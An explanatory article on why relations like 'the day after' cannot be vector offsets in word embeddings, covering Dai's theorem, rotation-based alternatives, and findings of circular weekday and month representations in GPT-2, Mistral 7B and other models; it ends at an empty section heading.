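# Circular representations of weekdays and months in language models, and what they mean for relations as vector offsets

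## Relations as offsets between vectors

Language models store each word as a vector, a list of numbers that fixes a point in a space. A long-standing account of word meaning holds that a relation between words corresponds to a fixed step in that space, so that the same step leads from France to Paris and from Japan to Tokyo. Relations that loop, such as "the day after" or "the month after", do not fit this account. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that OpenAI's GPT-2 and Mistral AI's Mistral 7B arrange the weekdays and the months in circles. The finding matters for interpretability, the study of how trained networks work internally, because many of its methods look for fixed steps and single directions.

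### Words as vectors

A vector is an ordered list of numbers. Two numbers mark a point on a page, and three mark a point in a room. The same rules for adding and subtracting apply to vectors of several hundred numbers. A program that learns word vectors usually starts from arbitrary values and adjusts them to better predict words from their neighbours in a large body of text. Words that occur in similar surroundings end up with similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

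The difference between two word vectors is their offset. The parallelogram model claims that all pairs of words in the same relation have the same offset. If A is to B as C is to D, then B − A equals D − C, and the missing fourth word lies near

D ≈ C + B − A.

The four points are then the corners of a parallelogram. In an artificial space with two coordinates, the first for royalty and the second for being female, man is at (0, 0), woman at (0, 1) and king at (1, 0). The offset from man to woman is (0, 1), and adding it to king gives (1, 1), the position of queen. The coordinates of real word vectors have no such labels, and the sum lands near queen but almost never exactly on it.

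### From mammals to word2vec

The model began as a theory of human reasoning. In *A Model for Analogical Reasoning*, Rumelhart and Abrahamson (1973) used a space of 30 common mammals that the psychologist Nancy Henley had built from people's ratings of how different the animals were. Three dimensions, roughly size, ferocity and humanness, accounted for the ratings reasonably well. For a problem such as "rat is to pig as goat is to what?", they computed the ideal point, goat + pig − rat, and predicted that people would favour whichever animal lay closest to it.

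Thirty-five students ranked four possible answers to each of 30 problems. The animal nearest the ideal point received 70.9% of the first choices, compared with the 25% expected by chance. A version of the theory with one adjustable parameter predicted how many students would rank each answer first, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.933 with the actual counts. In a second experiment, pairs of different problems shared an ideal point, so under the theory both problems in a pair should draw the same answers. The answers were mostly the same, though they differed somewhat more than chance would produce. This is good evidence, but it covers only one small, orderly set of words, in a space that was itself built from similarity ratings.

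Forty years later, the same arithmetic appeared in vectors that a network had learned from text. *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (Mikolov, Yih and Zweig, 2013) examined a recurrent neural network, which reads text one word at a time and carries a summary forward. The network was trained to predict the next word in 320 million words of broadcast news, not to solve analogies. Yet "King − Man + Woman" gave a vector very close to that of "Queen". On 8,000 questions about grammatical forms, such as "good is to better as rough is to what?", the best vectors gave the right word 39.6% of the time, while guessing would be right well under 1% of the time.

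The king and queen example is often credited to word2vec, a faster method from the same year. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) removed the slow middle layer of earlier networks. Skip-gram, one of their two designs, takes a single word and predicts the words around it. They also wrote a larger test, with 8,869 questions about meaning (capitals, currencies, family terms) and 10,675 about grammar. Skip-gram answered 55% of the meaning questions and 59% of the grammar questions correctly, while a recurrent network with vectors of the same size and the same training text answered 9% and 36%.

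### How analogy tests pick an answer

C + B − A seldom matches any word's vector exactly, so the program picks the word whose vector has the highest cosine with it, excluding A, B and C. This exclusion has a large effect on the result. When Linzen (2016) ran the test without it in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, the nearest word was C itself in 93% of cases and B in another 5%. The offset is often too short to move the sum far from C, and the expected answer is then chosen because it is the closest word still allowed.

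Linzen then tried ignoring the offset. Returning the nearest neighbour of C solved 70% of the plural questions, since "bananas" lies close to "banana" whatever the offset between other singulars and plurals. Subtracting the offset instead of adding it still solved 45%. Reversing the questions about American cities, so that they went from state to city, cut accuracy from 69% to 17%, partly because a state has many cities. Linzen concedes that a person would also rule out the three given words, but building that rule into the program weakens the score as evidence about geometry.

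The offset does contribute something. In Linzen's main set of vectors, the full method averaged 60%, 36 points more than the nearest-neighbour procedure, and it beat the simpler procedures in every category. How much the offset contributes depends on the relation and the test. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, a 2014 method that builds vectors from counts of which words occur near each other, scores 75% on one analogy test and below 30% on a larger, more varied one.

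### How well the model describes people

Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, collected human ratings for more than 5,000 comparisons between word pairs, covering ten types of relation. They checked whether pairs that people judged alike in their relation also had similar offsets in word2vec and GloVe. The fit was good for an agent and its instrument (farmer and tractor). It was also good for a place and the things found there (library and book) when the comparison used both the length and the direction of the offsets. The model failed when it used direction alone on synonyms, on contrasts such as old and young, and on pairs in which one word names what the other lacks, such as fire and cold. It failed on synonyms because their offsets are alike in being short, and the direction of those offsets carries little information.

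Chen and colleagues also found a problem that better vectors would not fix. People's ratings of an analogy can depend on which pair comes first, whereas the similarity of two offsets is the same in either order. People rated the comparison of "angry : smile" with "exhausted : run" 4.76 out of 7 when "angry : smile" came first, and 2.36 when "exhausted : run" did. They also accepted "nurse : patient" as analogous to "mother : baby", and "mother : baby" as analogous to "frog : tadpole", but rejected "nurse : patient" as analogous to "frog : tadpole". Two words can be related in several ways at once, and a single offset does not specify which relation is being compared.

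In a later experiment, Peterson and colleagues (2020) asked people to supply the fourth word themselves. Similarity to C predicted the full range of their answers better than the parallelogram did. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, suggested that this may be because people recognise good analogies more readily than they produce them. They gave the same 846 problems to six language models and asked 390 people to rate the completions. Answers from five of the six models received higher average ratings than the human answers, by between 0.08 and 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. The advantage was larger where the model's answers came closer to completing a parallelogram in GloVe space. It was no larger where they were closer to C, and if anything was smaller.

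This is good evidence that the parallelogram describes what makes an analogy good, but weaker evidence that people or networks use one to produce an analogy. Similarity to C still predicted the full set of answers better than the parallelogram did, for both people and models. The models' advantage disappeared when Liu and colleagues compared only the most frequent answers. When they looked for parallelograms inside four of the models, the internal vectors predicted human ratings much less well than GloVe did. A language model can therefore give answers that fit a parallelogram in a different vector space without using one to find them.

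### Activations, features and directions

Word2vec assigns each word the same vector in every sentence. A modern language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a starting vector. A series of layers then revises these vectors using the other tokens in the text, and the model uses the last layer's vectors to compute a probability for every possible next token. A token's vector at a given layer is called an activation. Unlike a word2vec vector, the activation for "May" can differ between a sentence about spring and one about permission.

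A feature is a property of the input that the model represents in its activations, for example that a word is plural or that a review is favourable. The simplest way to store a feature is to give it a direction, a fixed vector w, and to add more or less of that vector as the property is more or less present. An activation h then has the form

h = b + x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + …,

where b is a constant vector and each x gives the strength of one feature. The offset of the parallelogram model fits naturally into this picture: going from king to queen changes one x and leaves the rest alone.

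The linear representation hypothesis extends this picture to whole networks. Lee and colleagues adopt a distinction between a strong form, which holds that networks represent all features as directions, and a weak form, which holds that they represent some features this way. A single exception refutes the strong form as they state it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses a looser wording, "all or the vast majority", which a few exceptions would not refute. The weak form has plenty of support. For example, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) extracted linear representations of more than 500 concepts from large models, according to *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026). But Lee and colleagues point out that the weak form is hard to test, because its defenders can always reply that a failed case was not among the "some". They propose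 stating the claim for one feature, in one model, at one layer and on one set of inputs.

The word "linear" covers several claims. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) distinguish the claims that a relation is a displacement, that a simple function can read a property off an activation, and that activations are sums of feature directions. None of these strictly requires a feature to have only one dimension. A circle lies in a plane, which is linear and has two dimensions. Engels and colleagues describe their circles as linear in that they occupy a small flat subspace, and as non-linear in that they need more than one direction.

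A relation can also be linear without being an offset. Bouraoui, Jameel and Schockaert (2017), in *Probabilistic Relation Induction in Vector Space Embeddings*, give the example of matching wines with food. Wines may differ in sweetness and acidity while dishes differ in their ingredients, so no single offset leads from each wine to its dish. A matrix might still match them, because it combines the coordinates of one vector to produce those of another. Multiplying by a matrix and then adding a vector is an affine map, and an offset is the special case in which the matrix leaves every vector unchanged.

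### Tools for looking inside

Most of the evidence about such structures comes from four techniques. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, so that a researcher can plot vectors with hundreds of dimensions on a page. A probe is a simple function trained to read some quantity, such as the day of the week, from activations. Patching replaces part of an activation with a value that represents another input, to test whether the model's output changes to match that input. Steering changes an activation during a run to shift the output in a chosen way.

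PCA and probes can show that an activation contains information, but not that later layers use it. Lee and colleagues therefore separate the claim that a representation forms from the claim that the model uses it. Patching and steering provide evidence about use, because researchers change the activation and measure the effect on the answer.

### The arithmetic of the calendar

Calendar questions have a start item, a step and an answer, as in "three days after Friday is Monday". If the days are numbered from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6, Friday is 4, and 4 + 3 = 7. Dividing 7 by 7 leaves a remainder of 0, which is Monday. This is called modular arithmetic and is written 4 + 3 ≡ 0 (mod 7). Months work the same way with 12. If January is 0, then August is 7, and six months later is 13, which leaves a remainder of 1, or February. The period is the number after which the count repeats, which is 7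 for weekdays and 12 for months.

A model could answer such questions correctly without computing the answers this way, even if its activations contain a circle. Four claims should be kept separate: that no single offset fits the relation, that the days lie on a circle, that the model uses the circle when it answers, and that it finds the answer by moving along the circle by the required number of days.

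The first of these needs no experiment on a language model. Dai (2020), in *Word2vec Conjecture and A Limitative Result*, asked whether differences between vectors could represent every relation between words, and used the days of the week as a test case. Under the parallelogram model, the same vector must lead from each day to the next, including from Sunday back to Monday. Adding that vector seven times returns to the starting day, so it must be the zero vector, which would make the vectors for all seven days identical.

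## Why no single offset can mean "the day after"

### The proof

The argument against a single offset takes one line of algebra. Let v₀ to v₆ be the vectors for Monday to Sunday, and let r be the offset from each day to the next. The seven steps around the week add up to

(v₁ − v₀) + (v₂ − v₁) + … + (v₀ − v₆) = 7r.

Each day appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the left-hand side is zero, and r must be zero too. The argument holds for any number of dimensions, any training text and any way of learning the vectors, so it also applies to larger models.

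Dai proves a more general result with group theory, the branch of mathematics that studies operations one can combine and undo. Here the operations are "one day after", "two days after" and so on up to "seven days after", which leads from every day back to itself. The order of a relation is the smallest number of times one must apply it to return to the start. "The day after" has order 7, "the month after" has order 12 and "the hour after" has order 24. The antonym relation has order 2, since it leads from hot to cold and back to hot.

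A homomorphism is a map between two such systems that preserves combination. Assigning offsets to relations is a homomorphism, because applying one relation and then another corresponds to adding their offsets. Under any homomorphism, the order of the result divides the order of the original, so the offset for "the day after", which has order 7, would need order 1 or 7. A nonzero vector r has no finite order, because r, 2r, 3r and so on never equal zero, so the offset would have to be the zero vector. "One day after", "two days after" and all the rest would then share that same offset. Dai's theorem is that, for the same reason, offsets cannot represent any relation whose order is finite and greater than 1.

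The theorem assumes coordinates in which repeatedly adding a nonzero number to itself never gives zero, as with real or complex numbers. Remainders after division by 7 do not have this property. If the coordinates were remainders, we could number the days from 0 to 6, and adding 1 would always give the next day. A language model's coordinates are real numbers, so the assumption holds.

Word2vec compares vectors by their direction, but the seven offsets cannot all point the same way, even with different lengths, because they must add up to zero and positive multiples of a nonzero vector cannot. If negative multiples are allowed, all seven days can lie on one straight line, but then the offsets for "one day after" and "two days after" also lie along that line, so their directions don't distinguish the two relations.

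Dai also illustrates this with word statistics. On one common account, each coordinate of a word2vec vector approximates the logarithm of the probability that some other word occurs nearby, so equal offsets mean equal ratios of probabilities. Suppose "brunch" were 10% more common near each day's name than near the name of the day before. Seven steps from "Monday" lead back to "Monday", so "brunch" would have to be 1.1⁷, or about 1.95, times as common near "Monday" as near "Monday", which is impossible.

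### How much the offsets must disagree

The same sum shows how far the offsets are from agreeing. Let d₁, …, dₙ be the offsets around a cycle of n items, and suppose that they all have length L. Their sum is zero, so the squared length of the sum is also zero:

0 = |d₁ + … + dₙ|² = nL² + n(n − 1)L²c.

The first term collects the products of each offset with itself. The second collects the n(n − 1) products of different offsets, and c is their average cosine. Dividing by nL² gives

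c = −1/(n − 1).

The average cosine similarity between different offsets is −1/6 (about −0.17) for weekdays and −1/11 (about −0.09) for months. For a pair of antonyms it is −1, because the two offsets are exact opposites. Under the parallelogram model, it would be +1 in every case.

This identity holds for equal steps in any number of dimensions, whether or not the days lie on a circle, so an average cosine of −0.17 is not evidence of a circle. With unequal steps, the average cosine can even be positive. If the days lie at equal intervals along a line, from Monday at 0 to Sunday at 6, six of the offsets are +1 and the offset from Sunday back to Monday is −6. Of the 21 pairs of offsets, 15 have a cosine of 1 and 6 have a cosine of −1, for an average of 0.43. An offset of +1 is then exactly right for every day except Sunday, where it gives 7 instead of Monday's 0.

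### An analogy on a circle

Now put the days at equal intervals on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at 0 degrees. Each step is 360/7, or about 51.4 degrees, so Tuesday is at 51.4, Wednesday at 102.9, Thursday at 154.3 and Friday at 205.7. Take the question "Monday is to Tuesday as Thursday is to what?" In coordinates, Monday is (1, 0), Tuesday is (0.62, 0.78) and Thursday is (−0.90, 0.43). The parallelogram rule gives

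Thursday + (Tuesday − Monday) ≈ (−1.28, 1.22),

which lies in the direction of 136 degrees. The closest day is Thursday itself. The standard test excludes the three words in the question, and the closest day still allowed is Wednesday, 34 degrees away. Friday, the right answer, is 69 degrees away. The rule has moved backwards, because the step from Monday to Tuesday and the step from Thursday to Friday point 154 degrees apart.

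The table applies the same offset, Tuesday − Monday, to each of the other days.

| Start item | Direction of the sum | Closest day allowed | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 81° | Wednesday | Wednesday |
| Wednesday | 109° | Thursday | Thursday |
| Thursday | 136° | Wednesday | Friday |
| Friday | 165° | Thursday | Saturday |
| Saturday | 198° | Friday | Sunday |
| Sunday | 0° | Wednesday and Saturday tie | Monday |

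Only two of the six answers are right. One of them, the answer for Wednesday, is right only because of the exclusion rule, since the sum lies closest to Wednesday itself. For Sunday, the sum points exactly at the correct answer, Monday, but the rule excludes it because Monday is one of the words in the question. The circle is symmetrical, so the pattern is the same whichever pair of neighbouring days is used to calculate the offset.

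### Turning instead of adding

A rotation by 51.4 degrees about the centre of the circle takes every day to the next, including Sunday to Monday. In the plane of the circle, the matrix for this rotation is

R = [ 0.623 −0.782 ; 0.782 0.623 ],

where the semicolon separates the two rows. If the centre is at c, the rule for the next day is

vₖ₊₁ = c + R(vₖ − c) = Rvₖ + (I − R)c,

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. This is an affine map. The matrix and the added vector are the same for every day, although the resulting displacement differs from day to day.

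Applying R twice turns the circle by 103 degrees and gives "two days after". Applying it six times gives "six days after", which is also "the day before", and applying it seven times gives I. The rotation therefore has order 7, as the relation does. Dai suggests the equivalent method of treating the plane as the complex numbers and multiplying by e^(2πi/7).

Matrices can also represent relations that give different results when applied in a different order. Dai's example is travel on a globe, where going ten miles east and then ten miles north does not lead to quite the same place as going north first. Offsets cannot represent this difference, because a + b always equals b + a.

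The spacing in a real model is less regular than in the example. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) averaged the activations for each weekday in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Neighbouring averages were between 44 and 60 degrees apart, so a rotation by exactly 51.4 degrees would land near the next day's average but not on it.

### Several planes at once

A rotation can take each day to the next even if the day vectors don't lie in a single plane. It is enough that the dot product of two day vectors depends only on how far apart the days are in the week, so that Monday and Wednesday are as similar as Saturday and Monday. Text tends to produce roughly this pattern, because words for nearby dates appear in similar contexts. When the pattern holds exactly, replacing every day with the next leaves all the dot products unchanged, so some orthogonal matrix, one that preserves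 lengths and angles, takes each day to the next.

If one writes the dot products in a seven-by-seven table, each row is the row above it shifted by one place. Mathematicians call such a table circulant. Du, He and Su (2026), in *Uncovering Symmetry Transfer in Large Language Models via Layer-Peeled Optimization*, use the standard result that the same set of waves, the Fourier basis, splits every circulant matrix into independent parts. For weekdays, the parts are one direction that stays fixed and up to three planes:

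- In the first plane, each day is a turn of 51.4 degrees, and the days appear in calendar order.
- In the second plane, each day is a turn of 102.9 degrees. The order around the circle is Monday, Friday, Tuesday, Saturday, Wednesday, Sunday, Thursday.
- In the third plane, each day is a turn of 154.3 degrees. The order is Monday, Saturday, Thursday, Tuesday, Sunday, Friday, Wednesday.

Moving forward one month leaves the coordinate in one direction unchanged, produces rotations of 30, 60, 90, 120 and 150 degrees in five separate planes, and flips the sign of the coordinate in another direction.

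The similarities determine how much each plane contributes. If g(d) is the dot product of two days that are d days apart, the share of plane k is proportional to

g(0) + 2g(1)cos(2πk/7) + 2g(2)cos(4πk/7) + 2g(3)cos(6πk/7).

For example, let g be 1 for a day with itself, 0.6 for adjacent days, 0.3 for days two apart and 0.2 for days three apart. The first plane then accounts for 66% of the variation around the average day, the second for 23% and the third for 11%. A plot of the two directions with the most variation would show the days of the week in order.

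But if every pair of different days were equally similar, the three planes would hold equal shares. The days would be seven points at equal distances from one another, and an orthogonal matrix could step through them in any order. So a circle in calendar order requires both cyclic symmetry and similarities that give the first plane the largest share, as they do when similarity falls gradually with distance in the week.

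Du and colleagues found approximately circulant tables for the weekdays in several models with public weights, including a version of Mistral 7B. The tables cover both the vectors a model uses to score each possible next word and the last-layer activations from which it predicts the day after a given day.

### Why a good fit can mean nothing

Fitting an affine map that takes each of a model's seven day vectors to the next is a poor test of how the days are arranged, because in a large model the fit almost always succeeds whatever the arrangement. Seven points in thousands of dimensions normally have no special alignment, so some affine map can send them to any seven targets exactly. With vectors of 4,096 numbers, an affine map has about 16.8 million adjustable values, while seven pairs of days supply only 28,672 equations. An affine map could fit "the next day" just as well in a randomly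 shuffled week.

In a plane, an affine map has six adjustable values and the seven pairs supply 14 equations, so a good fit is informative, but only if the researcher chose the plane without using the calendar. Seven points without special alignment can be projected onto a plane in almost any arrangement, including a perfect circle in calendar order, so a researcher who searches for such a projection can find one. Principal component analysis avoids this problem because it selects the plane by the amount of variation alone, without using the day labels. Seven items can be arranged around a circle in 360 different orders, not counting direction, so calendar order would appear by chance about once in 360 times. For twelve months, the chance is about one in 20 million.

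Another safeguard is to hold out some pairs, for example by fitting the map to six pairs of days and checking whether it predicts the seventh. An unrestricted map in thousands of dimensions need not pass this test, since the six pairs don't determine its effect on the remaining day. Bouraoui and colleagues faced the same difficulty with ordinary relations. One pair is enough to estimate an offset, but estimating an arbitrary linear map takes more pairs than there are dimensions. They therefore reduced the vectors for the first words of the pairs to about half as many dimensions as they had pairs, and they scored their methods on held-out pairs.

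Their results show a drawback of this flexibility. They compared a linear map with a model that allows a spread of offsets around an average, using a ranking score with a maximum of 1. On the relation between a thing and its category, with 1,173 pairs, the linear map scored 0.91 and the offset model 0.75. On binary antonyms, with only 50 pairs, the linear map scored 0.24 and the offset model 0.50. The antonym scores are hard to interpret, however, because the test counted every reversed pair as wrong, even though antonyms are still antonyms in either order.

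*Rotate King to get Queen* (Ethayarajh, 2019) compared orthogonal matrices with offsets on the 14 relations of the word2vec analogy test, using GloVe vectors. Fitting the matrices to the word pairs themselves risked over-fitting, so Ethayarajh averaged the offsets for each relation, added that average to the vectors of 2,000 randomly chosen words, and then found the orthogonal matrix that best reproduced the shift. Offsets gave the right word 78.2% of the time, orthogonal matrices 76.1%, and unrestricted matrices found in a similar way 79.8%.

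So a rotation, perhaps combined with a reflection, can replace an offset where an offset already works. The experiment does not test cyclic relations. None of the 14 relations was a calendar cycle, and the procedure could not have found the rotation for weekdays. The seven weekday offsets average to zero, so shifting the 2,000 words by that average would not have moved them. The best orthogonal matrix would then be the identity, which maps every day to itself.

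### Earlier models that used matrices and rotations

Researchers had represented relations as matrices well before word2vec. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding*, Paccanaro and Hinton (2000) gave each concept a vector and each relation a matrix. They learned both together from facts of the form "concept, relation, concept", training the matrix times the first concept's vector to be close to the second's. Setting every vector to zero would meet that goal, so the training also rewarded distance from the vectors of wrong answers.

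One test used remainder arithmetic, the same kind of problem as the calendar. The concepts were the numbers 0 to 9, and the relations were adding or subtracting up to 4 and keeping only the last digit, so that 9 + 3 gives 2. After training on 70 of the 90 possible facts with two-dimensional vectors, the system answered all 90 correctly. Although a circle was not built into the system, the ten numbers ended up at the corners of a regular polygon, and each matrix was close to a rotation combined with a slight stretch.

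The numbers were not in counting order around the circle. Adding 1 was a turn of −108 degrees, or three places back out of ten, and adding 3 was a turn of 36 degrees, or one place forward. Any turn that visits all ten places before repeating works equally well, just as the turn in each of the three weekday planes visits all seven days. Learning only from such arithmetic therefore does not favour counting order.

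A larger version with the numbers 0 to 49 was harder. After training on 350 of the 450 facts, the system answered 446 correctly. Paccanaro and Hinton also tried the numbers 1 to 50 without wrapping, and the system arranged them in a spiral, with the small numbers near the centre. It answered all 430 facts correctly after training on 330.

For comparison, they used principal component analysis to complete the facts. It did very well on a version without wrapping and poorly on the one with it, for a reason similar to Dai's proof. The two inputs and the answer satisfy a single linear equation in ordinary addition, which a flat subspace can capture, but they satisfy no useful equation of this kind in remainder arithmetic.

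A matrix takes more examples to learn than an offset, which requires only one pair. In a small problem with the numbers 1 to 15, the system could place a missing number from one fact. To learn a missing operation, it usually needed four facts when all the vectors and matrices could adjust, and six when only the new matrix could.

*RotatE* (Sun, Deng and colleagues, 2019) used rotations to complete knowledge graphs, which are large collections of facts such as "A is married to B". An earlier system, TransE, represented every relation as an offset. Marriage is symmetric, so the same offset must lead from A to B and from B back to A, which is possible only if it is zero. TransE therefore pushes each married couple towards a single point. Sun and colleagues described this length-two case of Dai's theorem a year before Dai's paper.

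RotatE represents each person or thing as a list of complex numbers, each a point in a plane. A relation is a list of angles, and applying it rotates each point by the corresponding angle. A symmetric relation uses only angles of 0 and 180 degrees. The inverse of a relation uses the same angles in the opposite direction, and combining two relations adds their angles. "The day after" would use multiples of 51.4 degrees, as in the three weekday planes.

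Sun and colleagues reported that RotatE predicted missing facts better than earlier systems on four standard datasets. Some of these datasets contain many of the patterns that rotations handle well. In one, almost 81% of the test facts can be inferred from a directly linked fact, often because it is the same relation in reverse. RotatE also shares a limit with offsets, because angles add up to the same total in either order. "Mother's father" and "father's mother" would therefore have the same rotation.

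### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem applies only to relations that loop. The order of numbers, years or full dates does not loop. For example, moving forward one day at a time from 3 June 2026 never leads back to that date. A language model's activations depend on context, so the activation for "Monday" may also contain information about the date. A single offset could then lead from each date to the next, even though none leads from each weekday to the next.

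The theorem also concerns exact equality, which no real word vectors achieve for any relation. For a closed cycle, though, the single offset with the smallest total squared error is the average of the individual offsets, which is always zero. For any other choice r,

Σ|dᵢ − r|² = Σ|dᵢ|² + n|r|².

By this measure, adding any nonzero vector is worse than adding nothing and giving the start item as the answer.

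Analogy tests are more lenient because they take the closest permitted word as the answer. Suppose the weekdays lie on a regular circle and the test excludes only the start day. A short offset in any direction then gives the right neighbour for about half of the days, because it points forwards on one side of the circle and backwards on the other. If the days lie on a straight line instead, the right offset succeeds for six of the seven. A middling score on weekday analogies is therefore compatible with the theorem and is weak evidence about how the days are arranged.

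The theorem also allows a separate vector for each pair of days. Gupta and colleagues move an activation from one weekday to another by adding the difference between the two days' averages. There are 42 such differences, one for each ordered pair. The vector from Monday to Tuesday differs from the vector from Thursday to Friday, so the method is consistent with Dai's result. When such an intervention works, it shows that the differences between days affect the model's output, but not that a single vector represents "the day after".

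A model also doesn't have to apply one fixed map to its day vectors. It could convert the day to an ordinary number, add the step and convert the sum back to a day. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) presents evidence that Llama-3.1-8B uses this kind of addition, in base 10, to answer weekday questions.

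## Finding the circles in trained models

The proof rules out a single offset but doesn't show how a trained model arranges the weekdays. Engels and colleagues found the circles with a search that used no information about the calendar. To find out whether language models have features that need more than one dimension, they first defined such a feature and then sorted through thousands of candidates from GPT-2 and Mistral 7B.

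### What makes a feature two-dimensional

A two-dimensional plot may just combine two one-dimensional features. Engels and colleagues give the example of latitude and longitude, which they treat as separate features because they are independent. Dog breed is another example. If each breed has its own direction, the breeds are one-dimensional features that never occur together.

They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into parts a and b in one of two ways:

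- The parts are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). The feature is then separable.
- The inputs fall into two groups that do not overlap, and b is zero throughout one of them. The feature is then a mixture, with p = w·p₁(a)δ(b) + (1 − w)·p₂(a, b). Here w is the share of inputs in the group where b is zero, and δ(b) puts all of that group's probability at b = 0.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift splits it in either way. A circle is irreducible. Its coordinates depend on each other at every rotation, because a point's horizontal position leaves at most two possible vertical positions. A straight line also meets a circle in at most two points, so few inputs can be at zero along any one direction.

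Noisy activations never meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close they come. The separability index is

S(f) = min I(a; b),

where I is the mutual information, the amount that one part reveals about the other, and the minimum is over all rotations. It is zero if some rotation makes the parts independent. For a plane, their program tries 1,000 angles and estimates the information at each one by counting points in a 40-by-40 grid. The mixture index is

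M_ε(f) = max P(|v·f + c| < ε√E[(v·f + c)²]),

where the maximum is over all directions v and shifts c. It gives the largest share of points that fits inside a narrow band. The half-width of the band is ε, which they set to 0.1, times the root-mean-square distance of the points from its centre line. An irreducible feature has a high S and a low M.

Neither index measures roundness or calendar order. If each day formed a tight cluster, S would be high for almost any arrangement of the seven clusters in the plane, because a token's horizontal position would usually identify its day, and therefore its vertical position. Tight clusters also raise M, because a band through two of them contains two-sevenths of the points if the days are equally common.

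The result also depends on how many dimensions are included. If the weekdays occupy all three planes described earlier, they span six dimensions, so some direction is zero for six of the days and nonzero for the seventh. The weekdays as a whole would then count as a mixture, even if their main plane did not. Engels and colleagues calculated the indices only for planes.

### The search

A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite each activation x as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. One matrix, E, determines how much of each dictionary vector to use, with negative amounts set to zero (an operation called ReLU). Another matrix, D, contains the dictionary vectors themselves. Training minimises

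‖x − D·ReLU(Ex)‖² + λ·(number of dictionary vectors used),

with a smoother penalty in place of the count.

Two dictionary vectors are enough to span the plane of a circle, but the autoencoder would then need both of them for most points. The penalty favours a larger set of vectors spread around the circle, with only a few in use at each point. Neighbouring vectors in such a set are similar, so a circle should show up as a group of similar dictionary vectors. Engels and colleagues confirmed this on artificial circles and then applied the method to language models:

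1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the activations at one layer.
2. Group the dictionary vectors by cosine similarity.
3. Reconstruct the activations using only the vectors in one group, and ignore tokens that use none of them.
4. Apply PCA to the reconstructions and inspect the resulting planes, either by eye or with the two indices.

For GPT-2 small, they used an autoencoder Joseph Bloom had already published. They divided its roughly 25,000 dictionary vectors for layer 7 into 1,000 clusters and inspected about 500 of them by eye. Three stood out because they showed the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each arranged in order around a ring.

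They then ranked all 1,000 clusters by S × (1 − M), using averages over several planes. Days came 9th, months 28th and years 15th. Another formula for combining the indices ranked them 8th, 105th and 12th, so the months' rank depends heavily on the formula. The rankings show that clusters people had already picked out tend to score well on the indices. They are weaker evidence that a high score identifies a meaningful feature, and Engels and colleagues were unsure whether they had failed to interpret some of the other high-scoring clusters.

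For Mistral 7B, they trained their own autoencoders at layers 8, 16 and 24, on more than a billion tokens. Each autoencoder had 65,536 dictionary vectors, too many for the clustering method they had used on GPT-2, so they linked each vector to its two nearest neighbours, removed links with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected group as a cluster. Layer 8 gave about 2,700 clusters. They inspected roughly 2,000 of them, and only the days and the months stood out. The weekday cluster disappeared only when the similarity cut-off was so low that everything merged, or so high that every vector was its own cluster.

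The search found only two clear examples in 2,000 clusters. Engels and colleagues suggest that such features may be rare, that their clustering may miss some, or that most may need more than two dimensions.

### Cones, bends and open curves

In GPT-2, the rings are clearest in the second and third principal components. The first component measures intensity, and the rings get wider as intensity increases, so Engels and colleagues suggest that the overall shape is closer to a cone than to a flat circle.

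In Mistral 7B, "weekend" lies between "Saturday" and "Sunday", and the seasons lie among the months, with "winter" between "December" and "January". These positions match the meanings of the words, but they could arise without the model representing time as a continuous circle. A word that occurs in similar contexts to "Saturday" and "Sunday" would lie near both in any arrangement that puts similar words together.

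In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) scaled every vector to length 1 and plotted the Mistral clusters in three dimensions. The days and months form the familiar circles when seen from above, but other angles show that the loops also rise and fall along the third component. The smaller weekday planes described earlier would produce such bends.

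Modell and colleagues suggest that bends may be useful to the model. On a flat circle, any linear function rises and falls only once per loop. A later layer could use such a function to separate summer from winter, but not to identify the months with 31 days, which alternate with shorter months for most of the year. On a loop that bends into more dimensions, a linear function can rise and fall more often. They offer this as a working hypothesis and did not test whether models use the bends.

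Their main result is that lengths along such a curve are proportional to lengths in the calendar, however much the curve bends. It assumes that the cosine similarity of two unit vectors is g(d²), where d is the distance between the things they represent, such as the number of days between two dates. The vectors are then √(2 − 2g(d²)) apart, which is approximately √(−2g′(0))·d for small d. Adding up many small steps gives the same proportion for longer stretches of the curve.

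Modell and colleagues tested this prediction on an OpenAI embedding model, which turns a whole text into one vector of 3,072 numbers. The vectors for the dates from "1st January" to "31st December" formed a loop. To estimate distances along it, they linked each point to its nearest neighbours and added up the lengths of the links between dates. These distances had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of days between the dates, counted the shorter way round the year. To get this match, they had to keep only the first few principal components, although the remaining components often had clear structure too. The estimates are also fragile, because one wrong link creates a shortcut across the loop, and they say that researchers often have to remove such links by hand.

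A plot of representations can look round even when the relation between them is not cyclic. Engels and colleagues describe the years in GPT-2 as circular, although 1999 does not lead back to 1900. Modell and colleagues treated the years as an open curve and found them in almost perfect order along it (rank correlation above 0.99), with recent years further apart. Distances along the curve had a correlation of 0.99 with differences in log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released.

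### Comparing a circle with other shapes

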